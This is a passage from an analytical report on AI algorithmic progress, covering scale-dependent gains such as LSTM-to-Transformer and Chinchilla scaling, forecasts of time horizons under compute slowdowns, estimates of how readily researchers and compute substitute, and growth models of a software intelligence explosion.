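| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% | yes |
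| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% | yes |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% | no |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% | |

Two changes therefore account for 88 percent of the reconstructed progress, measured in doublings. Epoch AI has also suggested that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few methods.

The largest Transformer in the experiment had 29 million parameters. A compute-optimal run at that size takes about 10¹⁷ operations, so reaching the 2023 budgets means extrapolating by a factor of roughly 100,000. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two scaling trends by 25 percent either way, the two changes still made up most of the total. A harder problem is that researchers have spent years learning to tune large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the curve predicts. It is also unclear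 how many developers followed the Kaplan rule.

The total also falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data may explain part of the gap, given how much it contributed in Patel and Han's experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data sets. The older estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that the link between budgets and measured efficiency could have inflated it about tenfold.

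### If compute stopped growing

By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the Transformer was about 77 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM at 2017 training budgets. At 2023 budgets, it was at least 352 times as efficient. A developer that adopted it in 2017 and never expanded its compute budget would have stayed at the 77-fold gain. A researcher who measured progress against LSTMs would have recorded another 4.6-fold gain between those years even if nobody had invented anything.

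Small developers have been in roughly that position. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that total algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ operations was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in a decade.

A freeze on compute could also keep researchers from recognising good ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and saw little benefit. It became important once models grew. But layer normalisation proved useful in small models as well as large ones. A company with fixed compute would keep finding improvements like layer normalisation, but it could easily discard a method like multi-query attention after a disappointing test.

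Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future. It finds somewhat stronger support for the conclusion that attempts to limit algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing would fail. A plausible reason is that methods developers already know would become more valuable as compute budgets rose, whatever happened to new research.

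### How often companies measure

The size of the distortion depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress against recent baselines, so their figures are only slightly inflated. Suppose a method gives a 1.1-fold gain when researchers discover it and a 4-fold gain after training budgets have grown a thousandfold. Someone who measured only at the end would credit algorithms with the whole 4-fold gain. A company that updates its baseline every year includes the effect of only one year of budget growth. The baseline already contains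 older methods, so any extra gain they get from more compute raises both sides of the comparison and mostly cancels out.

Davidson works through one such year with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 on 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 on 3 × 10²⁵. It then uses its 2025 scaling curve to estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. To remove the effect of the larger budget, it would have to train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ operations and repeat the comparison.

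| Comparison | Compute used by 2026 methods | Compute 2025 methods would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the larger 2026 budget | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3-fold |
| With the 2025 budget | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5-fold |

In this example, efficiency doubles 1.7 times by the usual calculation and 1.3 times when compute is held fixed, so about a quarter of the measured progress depends on using more compute. Davidson concludes that scale dependence probably does little to rule out AI progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, a possibility studied in more detail with growth models.

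The argument about baselines is sound, so the worst distortion should appear in studies that compare models a decade apart. The claim that the remaining distortion is small has much less support. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and the 2.5-fold figure could as easily have been 1.5-fold. A company could settle this by training its newest methods on last year's budget, and Davidson asks companies to publish such results.

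Even that test would leave out part of compute's role. It would measure how well the 2026 methods work with less training compute, but researchers may have needed the larger stock of chips to discover those methods.

### Slower compute growth and longer time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put that role at the centre of a forecast. They asked what would happen to METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

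growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = k × growth of experiment compute

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent, and k measures how much progress researchers get from more experiments. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, both terms in the first equation are proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

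The result depends on strong assumptions, most importantly that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, human or artificial, does not speed up that progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. They also assume that s stays constant as models grow.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the second assumption on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, each tenfold increase was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, and 95 percent after a correction for models trained on more or less data than was optimal. But the line curved slightly downwards at the highest levels of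 compute, and they don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

For the forecast they used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in September 2025. In these, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The delays they project are large:

| Milestone | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, half completed | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, half completed | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
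| One-month tasks, 80 percent completed | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, half completed, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If the horizon doubled every 14 months instead of every 7, a milestone four doublings away would be reached 28 months late, and one eight doublings away would be reached 56 months late. In the last row of the table, s declines as compute grows instead of staying constant, which also fits the open models somewhat better.

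Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model. With weights estimated for OpenAI and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. They think a company short of money for chips would probably hire more slowly too, which would bring the figure back towards 50.

The model fits recent history less well. It treats the growth of the time horizon as constant from 2019 to 2025, but Epoch AI dates a 40 percent acceleration to October 2024. Growth in the best ECI scores had already sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on RL. If compute kept growing at its old rate, the model can't account for the acceleration. It could be right about the long-run effect of compute and still miss occasional jumps from new training methods.

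The slowdown has not begun. OpenAI's data-centre capacity, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company projects slower growth only from about 2028. The forecast will therefore remain largely untested until then.

### How much of the growth came from software?

Whitfill and colleagues used the same framework to estimate algorithmic progress. They divided the observed growth of the time horizon by s to get the implied growth of effective compute, then subtracted the growth of physical compute. This left algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year. Unlike the estimate by Ho and colleagues, this one includes gains from RL and other training after pretraining. But any error in s causes an error in the estimate, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

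Tadepalli turned this into a share. In natural logarithms, a 3.5-fold gain is 1.27 a year, and growth in training compute of 4.5-fold a year is 1.50. Software's share of time-horizon growth is then:

1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50) = 46 percent

Tadepalli gives a range of 31 to 71 percent. Another calculation using the rate from Ho and colleagues gives 40 percent, and a separate study of a combined benchmark index gives 52 percent, both within that range.

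The 46 percent share reflects where past gains came from, but it doesn't establish how fast capability would grow if compute stopped growing. Tadepalli's calibration assumes that progress would then continue at 46 percent of its former speed. In Whitfill and colleagues' own model, however, software progress comes from growing experiment compute, so if that growth stopped, algorithms would still improve, but at a percentage rate that fell towards zero.

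### Compute and research staff grew together

The two readings are hard to tell apart because companies steadily expanded their computing and their research staff at the same time, so very different accounts of each input's effect can fit the record equally well. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the training budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Estimates of staff growth at OpenAI range from 1.6-fold (used by Whitfill and colleagues) to 2.3-fold (cited by Tadepalli).

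An example with invented numbers shows how wide the disagreement can be. Suppose that every year experiment compute grew 4-fold, research staff grew 2-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold. Suppose also that the logarithm of efficiency's growth factor equals a times the logarithm of compute's growth factor plus b times the logarithm of staff's. Each pair of values for a and b below fits these growth rates exactly.

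| What drove progress | a | b | Past growth of efficiency | Growth if compute stays flat and staff keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0.79 | 0 | 3-fold a year | none in the long run |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.79 | 3-fold a year | 1.7-fold a year |
| Staff alone | 0 | 1.58 | 3-fold a year | 3-fold a year |

More years of the same steady growth wouldn't help tell the rows apart, because every row would still predict 3-fold progress. A more exact measure of algorithmic progress wouldn't help either, because it would only replace the 3 with a more accurate number in every row. The time trend in older studies has the same weakness. Gundlach and colleagues point out that gains attributed to the passage of time may come from the larger budgets of later years.

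Retraining old designs avoids part of the problem because the experimenter decides how much compute each one receives. The scaling comparison between LSTMs and Transformers is therefore better evidence than a historical correlation, even though its models were small. It shows that the value of a known method can depend heavily on compute, but not how many experiments or researchers it took to find the method. To learn that, researchers need to study companies or periods in which one input grew much faster than the other.

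## Statistical estimates of whether researchers and compute can replace each other

Using prices partly avoids the problem that compute and research staff grew together. Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies changed their mix of compute and researchers as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. A stronger shift towards compute implies a higher σ, the elasticity of substitution. This method needs no measure of algorithmic progress, but it assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs.

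### From prices to an elasticity

Let w be the cost of a researcher, r the price of a unit of compute, H the number of researchers and K the compute spent on research. A company wants a certain amount of research effort at the lowest total cost, wH + rK. At that point, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on researchers. Otherwise the company could save money by shifting a dollar from one to the other. With the constant-elasticity formula for research effort, this condition becomes:

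(γ/(1 − γ)) × (K/H)^(−1/σ) = r/w

The left side is the extra effort from one more unit of compute, divided by the extra effort from one more researcher. Solving for K/H and taking logarithms gives an equation that Whitfill and Wu could estimate:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + σ × ln(γ/(1 − γ))

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line that relates the mix of inputs to their relative price. If researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute, a company with σ = 0.5 will use about three times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 1 it will use ten times as much, and with σ = 2 a hundred times. At σ = 1 the change in quantities exactly offsets the change in prices, so the share of the budget spent on each input stays the same. If compute takes a growing share of the budget as it gets cheaper, σ is above 1.

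The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from PitchBook, a financial data provider, training compute from Epoch AI's records of notable models, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They took wages from financial statements for most years at DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and used job advertisements and salary websites for the rest. They assumed that AI systems did no research work before 2025.

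### Opposite answers from the same purchases

The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes. Its standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 once Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in the data.

They then changed the definition of the second input. As models grow, a convincing test of a new idea may have to grow with them, so what matters might be how many experiments near the scale of the best models a company can afford. Whitfill and Wu measured this as E = x × K/T, where T is the compute used for training and x reflects how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are good enough, x is 1,000. The equation gains a term for training compute:

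ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 when errors in the data are included. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. If the true value is near zero, researchers and near-frontier experiments are close to perfect complements.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. A company keeps the same staff while its researchers become ten times as expensive relative to a unit of compute. Its research compute and the size of its frontier training runs both grow 100-fold.

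| Input | Price relative to a researcher | Amount per researcher | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of compute | falls to a tenth | rises 100-fold | 2 |
| Near-frontier experiment | rises tenfold | unchanged | 0 |

Compute became cheaper per operation, and the company bought far more of it. But each experiment needed 100 times the compute, so the price of an experiment rose tenfold, and the company still bought as many experiments per researcher as before. The same pattern appears in Whitfill and Wu's data, where the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

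Whitfill and Wu see arguments for each version. The first uses better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, which instead fell from 2.58 to about zero.

### The missing figures for research compute

The weakest data are the figures for research compute, which the companies don't publish. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to all four companies in every year.

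The estimated level of research compute is probably far too low. Their method implies that OpenAI's research in 2024 took about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have cost roughly $30 million, but the company reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. The ratio of experiments to training is then nine to one instead of one to three, though part of the difference may come from what each source counts as training.

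An error of the same size in every year would only shift the constant, but a change over time in the ratio of research compute to training compute would affect σ. If research compute in the example had grown only 30-fold while training runs grew 100-fold, σ would be about 1.5 in the first row and 0.5 in the second. If research compute had grown 300-fold, the two values would be 2.5 and −0.5. So if companies expanded their training runs faster than their research compute, the true elasticity would be closer to 1 than either published estimate.

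The one-third assumption weakens the second estimate more than the first. Research compute is training compute divided by three, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation. This helps explain why the second version accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Once the regression controls for training compute, only the number of staff is left to explain. The −0.10 therefore means that, at a given level of training compute, companies did not employ fewer people when researchers were relatively expensive. That is mild evidence that researchers and compute are complements. The estimate can't show whether companies ran fewer experiments when experiments became more expensive, because the assumption fixes the number of experiments at the same value for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research compute to training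 compute has changed.

The same flaw weakens the argument against the first version. Adding training compute to the equation was bound to change σ a lot, because the outcome variable consists largely of training compute.

### Other ways to run the regression

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and prices.

| Change to the analysis | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
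|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| 2024 left out | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict the price ratio | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1 and, with a standard error of 0.10, not significantly different from 1. The finding that researchers and raw compute are substitutes therefore depends on how one calculates the price of compute. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also consistent with 1.

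The last row addresses the possibility that researchers became more productive for some unrelated reason. Companies might then pay them more and also give them more compute, which would look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price ratio that local wages for skilled work predicted. The results barely changed, although local wages were a fairly weak predictor in the near-frontier version.

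Critics have also questioned whether AI companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. A fast-growing company can't absorb a thousand new researchers at the going wage, because somebody has to train and manage them. Shares make up much of employees' pay, and their value has risen enormously. Some compute came through partnerships such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, perhaps not at market prices. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its progress 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold. If so, the company should spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute, but AI companies appear to spend more on the compute. Either the guess is wrong or something other than current prices determines the mix.

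A further objection applies only to the raw-compute estimate of 2.58. Better algorithms let researchers run the same experiment with fewer operations, so the price of an experiment of fixed quality has fallen faster than the price of chips. Adjusting for this would change the price and the quantity of experiments by the same factor, which would move the estimate closer to 1 but not below it. In the near-frontier version, the adjustment cancels out.

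Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, because the estimates depend more on how an experiment is defined than on which sample is used, and they don't establish which definition is correct.

### Elasticities borrowed from other industries

Before these estimates existed, people had to argue from other industries. The usual source is the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who in 2014 estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) gives their later range for the United States as 0.5 to 0.7, with the caveat that it concerns traditional capital rather than AI. Factory machines produce goods, while research compute produces information about which ideas work, and there is no strong reason to expect the same elasticity for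 both.

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), also uses a low value for how well different kinds of work can replace each other across the economy. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives the default for the relevant parameter, ρ, as −0.65, which corresponds to σ = 1/(1 + 0.65), or about 0.61. The model treats research and development as a single sum of money and doesn't divide it between researchers and compute, so this figure doesn't directly measure how well one can replace the other. The model also allows only values below 1 for the elasticity between tasks, so the 0.61 isn't evidence against higher values. GATE's developers say there is very little evidence for parameters of this kind, and the economist Ben Golub, in a review of the model, criticised it for keeping the relationship between humans and machines fixed.

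Any σ below 1 limits the speed of software progress with today's compute to γ^(1/ρ) times the current speed, where γ is again the weight of compute. Most discussions set γ to 0.5. However, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of research spending, with a central value of 67 percent. In a competitive market, that share would equal compute's current weight.

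| σ | Ceiling if γ is 0.5 | Ceiling if γ is 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.61 (GATE's tasks) | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 (American manufacturing) | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7 |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 | 55 |
| 1 | none | none |

When σ is close to 1, small differences in it have very large effects. With equal weights, increasing σ from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 32 times the current speed to about 1,000 times, and no existing estimate is precise enough to distinguish those two values. The weight given to compute matters nearly as much, although people rarely argue about it.

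### Epoch AI's case for complements

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives three reasons to expect compute to hold back automated research. The first is the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7, which Epoch AI argues is low enough to stop any acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency improves tenfold.

The second is that, of the areas of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest improvement in efficiency, each at around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter. But staff numbers also grew quickly, and Epoch AI accepts that this pattern can't show how far researchers could replace experiments.

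Epoch AI's third reason is that automation has taken over much of the work in research without speeding it up dramatically. Software libraries replaced a great deal of programming and laboratory equipment replaced manual work, but the benefits were modest, as one would expect if the remaining tasks limited the overall pace. However, this evidence concerns how research tasks depend on each other, and is only weak evidence about whether researchers depend on experiments. It also predates the faster progress that some measures recorded in 2026.

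Epoch AI writes that no good estimate of the elasticity exists for AI research and that a value of 1 or more remains possible. It considers comparison with other industries the best starting point.

### Davidson's replies

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson says that economists' estimates correspond to ρ between −1.2 and −0.15 (σ between about 0.45 and 0.87) and gives seven reasons why the true value for AI research is probably higher.

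Elasticities of substitution borrowed from other industries are an uncertain guide to AI research. They are hard to measure in any industry, and most studies observe changes of only about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could raise the ratio of labour to compute by many orders of magnitude. These problems justify more uncertainty rather than a higher estimate. Substitution could just as easily become harder outside the observed range, for example if researchers first use their extra time to replace the experiments that are easiest to do without.

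Davidson also notes that elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but later invent methods that suit the new mix of labor and capital. Davidson thinks AI researchers working at great speed could make that adjustment in days or weeks. However, the long-run evidence comes from economies in which capital kept growing, whereas here the stock of chips is fixed. New research methods also need testing, which uses scarce compute.

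Davidson next argues that the economic studies count workers without measuring how good or how fast they are. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That alone would exceed the ceiling of 5 for the manufacturing elasticity. But in the formula, better researchers count as more labour, so the same ceiling applies to them as to extra researchers. Davidson's argument works only if skill also lets researchers learn more from each experiment. That is plausible, but eight guesses are weak evidence for it.

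The most important disagreement is about experiments. Davidson argues that the number of experiments is the scarce input, and that more efficient algorithms let a company run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to frontier scale matter, and that their number stays fixed when experiments and frontier models benefit from the same efficiency gains. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to draw conclusions from smaller and smaller tests. Davidson also points out that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute over the past decade. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

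The historical response is weak because it relies on a world total, which doesn't show what happened inside the leading companies. A company that raised its spending on training 100-fold could have raised its research compute by the same factor and kept running the same number of tests. If the number of tests did fall inside those companies while progress continued, an elasticity near zero would be very hard to defend. Checking whether it fell requires yearly figures on research compute, which Whitfill and Wu lacked.

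In a guest article published by Epoch AI, Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago reported his team's finding that the methods that improve large models most also took the most compute to find and validate. This supports the sceptic's view of small tests, as does the earlier finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. But researchers may have used more compute than they needed, since they had little reason to look for smaller tests when compute was plentiful.

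Davidson's sixth reason is that the ceilings implied by economic estimates are implausibly low. He considers a limit below 10 times the current speed implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because a vast supply of excellent researchers could choose better ideas, design better tests, stop failing runs early and optimise every stage of the work. He therefore concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He reasons in the opposite direction from Epoch AI, starting with a judgement about the maximum speed and deriving the elasticity from it. His range also depends on his assumption of equal weights. If compute has a weight of 0.67, a ceiling of 30 requires a σ of about 0.89, which would raise his lower bound.

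The last reason is that AI can improve in several ways, and a company needs only one that doesn't depend heavily on compute. It might generate better training data, write better software around an existing model or extrapolate from tiny experiments. A single elasticity would then understate how easily companies could adapt. All these methods still require some test runs, so the argument holds only if the test runs for at least one method use little compute.

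Past growth also gives reason to doubt that the elasticity between researchers and raw compute is low. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the research workforce by three or four. If σ were well below 1, researchers should have become extremely scarce relative to compute, and companies should have spent a falling share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper. Instead, that share rose. Researchers and compute could still be complements, but only if compute is measured in near-frontier experiments instead of operations, because the number of such experiments has changed much less.

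Both the statistical estimates and this argument therefore depend on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Davidson's range of 0.83 to 1 seems reasonable if experiments can grow more slowly than the models, but Epoch AI's lower values are more plausible if experiments have to grow in full proportion. Davidson allows for that possibility and puts the chance of a very large acceleration on fixed hardware at only 10 to 40 percent.

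### Data that would narrow the range

The simplest improvement would be for companies to publish their research compute separately from their training compute each year, along with the number of researchers and engineers they employ. Whitfill and Wu could then repeat their regression without the one-third assumption. Spending records are improving. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But AI agents now do part of the research, so a count of human staff no longer measures research labour in the most recent years.

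Experiments would not rely on market prices. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute across teams inside an AI company. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI agents instead of human researchers to reduce the cost. Trials of a few weeks would still favour ideas that researchers can test quickly.

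The cheapest proposal, from Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If the first two gains multiply to less than the third, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. For example, with equal weights and σ = 0.5, doubling either input alone raises research effort 1.33-fold. Those two gains multiply to 1.78, which is less than the 2-fold gain from doubling both.

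A doubling is too small to distinguish between values of σ. Twice as many researchers would raise research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if it is 1 and 1.46-fold if it is 2, and no manager can guess accurately enough to tell these apart. The gaps are much wider for a tenfold increase, so the survey would be more informative if it asked about larger changes, although managers have less experience of those.

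None of these methods directly tests whether small experiments are good enough. To test that, researchers would have to try many new techniques at several scales and check how often the winners in small runs also win in large ones. Ho and Whitfill note that only organisations able to pay for a frontier training run could complete this test. Those companies may already hold much of the evidence, because they routinely try ideas on small models before using them in large ones. A record of which small-scale results held up at full scale, and which did not, would show how small a useful experiment can be.

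## Growth models of AI that improves AI

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how compute and labour combine into research effort at one moment. It leaves out what happens over the following months, as better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Growth models add this feedback. Researchers use them mostly to study whether a *software intelligence explosion* is possible, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. If such an explosion is possible, a shortage of chips would hold back AI much less than the supply forecasts suggest.

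### The law of motion

Nearly all the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. For AI, let A be the efficiency of algorithms and Ȧ the amount by which A rises per unit of time:

Ȧ = θ × F^λ × A^(1 − β)

F is research effort, which compute and labour produce together, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work, since people who do research at the same time often try the same ideas. With λ = 0.6, twice the effort yields only 1.5 times the progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

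Ȧ/A = θ × F^λ × A^(−β)

With β = 0.25, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 16 percent if research effort (staff and equipment) stays the same. For the growth rate to stay constant, research effort has to keep rising so that λ × (growth of F) = β × (growth of A).

The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to research*, r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Under steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives an example from outside AI. American productivity grew 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research inputs grew 5.15 percent a year, which gives an r of about 0.27. A doubling of research effort therefore raised productivity by about a fifth.

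### When AI supplies the researchers

Whitfill and Wu suppose that at some date AI becomes able to do everything a human researcher does. If one AI researcher takes c units of compute to run, and a company has H human researchers and an amount K_inf of inference compute, its research labour is:

L = H + A × K_inf / c

The chips are fixed, but each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers they can run. Once AI researchers far outnumber human ones, L grows in proportion to A. Whether the extra labour raises research effort fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find depends on σ.

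If σ is above 1, labour can replace experiment compute without limit, and F eventually grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β (r > 1).

If σ equals 1, F is K^γ × L^(1 − γ), where K is the fixed experiment compute and γ is its weight. F then grows only as A^(1 − γ), and the growth rate is proportional to A^((1 − γ)λ − β). The condition becomes (1 − γ) × r > 1, which is harder to meet. If γ is one half, r has to exceed 2.

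If σ is below 1, the fixed experiment compute puts a ceiling on F. Near the ceiling, more AI researchers add almost nothing, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β). It can rise only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. Experience in other industries also suggests that β is positive. Cunningham and colleagues note that, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research.

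The table below applies these formulas to a company that starts with one unit each of labour and experiment compute. The parameter values (λ = 0.6, β = 0.25, γ = 0.5) are the central ones in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Each entry is the growth rate of efficiency as a multiple of the starting rate.

| σ | Once A has risen 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
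|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 5 | 55 |

With σ at 0.9, growth accelerates slightly at first, peaks when efficiency has improved about 20-fold, and then slows. A σ below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but allows a temporary burst. The table also omits the jump in speed when a company first replaces its researchers with a much larger number of AI systems.

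The result for σ below 1 depends on the assumption that better algorithms increase only the supply of labour. Davidson argues that they also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency multiplied the number of useful experiments as well as the number of researchers, both inputs would grow in proportion to A, and so would F, whatever the value of σ. The condition would then return to r > 1. Sceptics reply that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, which would restore the ceiling.

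### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

If the growth rate rises as a power of A, efficiency in the equations reaches infinity on a definite date, but the equations must stop fitting well before then. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even growth that roughly follows this path is less likely than the equations imply, because they treat the feedback as continuous. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*.

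Suppose A starts at 1 and follows Ȧ = A², with time in years. A then becomes infinite after one year. If the improvements arrive once a year instead, each adding A² to A, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. For A to become infinite, a company would have to complete infinitely many generations in a finite time. If the first generation took two years and each later generation took half as long as the one before, they would all fit into four years. If every generation took at least a month, A would still be finite at every date.

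Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. He concludes that, when the feedback is strong, growth is by default faster than exponential but never infinite. An 1,800-fold gain in four years would still be dramatic. If there is a minimum generation time, elapsed time can become a bottleneck when labour is plentiful. Experiments and training runs take days or months, and on a fixed stock of chips a company can shorten them only by making them smaller or more efficient. Jones's equation has no such limit, and Ho and Whitfill point out that it would allow an unlimited number of researchers to make unlimited software progress in five minutes.

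Because A measures efficiency, the models describe a growing number of AI researchers of a given ability, which Ord calls a labour explosion. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since a company could also use its research to make the AI more intelligent. Nobody has a good measure of how much a smarter researcher is worth compared with a larger number of ordinary ones.

### Published estimates of r

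Progress accelerates only if r exceeds a threshold of at least 1, so several groups have tried to estimate r from the history of software.

| Field | Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | about 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, from limited experience | Erdil and colleagues | | 0.46–3.67 |
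| Solvers for logic problems | Erdil and colleagues | | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI software in general | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Most of these ranges include 1. The chess estimate is the narrowest because the data are unusually good. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has received frequent updates since 2013, and its developers record how much stronger each version plays. Erdil and colleagues convert these gains into compute saved. But chess programs are a small field, and part of their progress came in one jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks.

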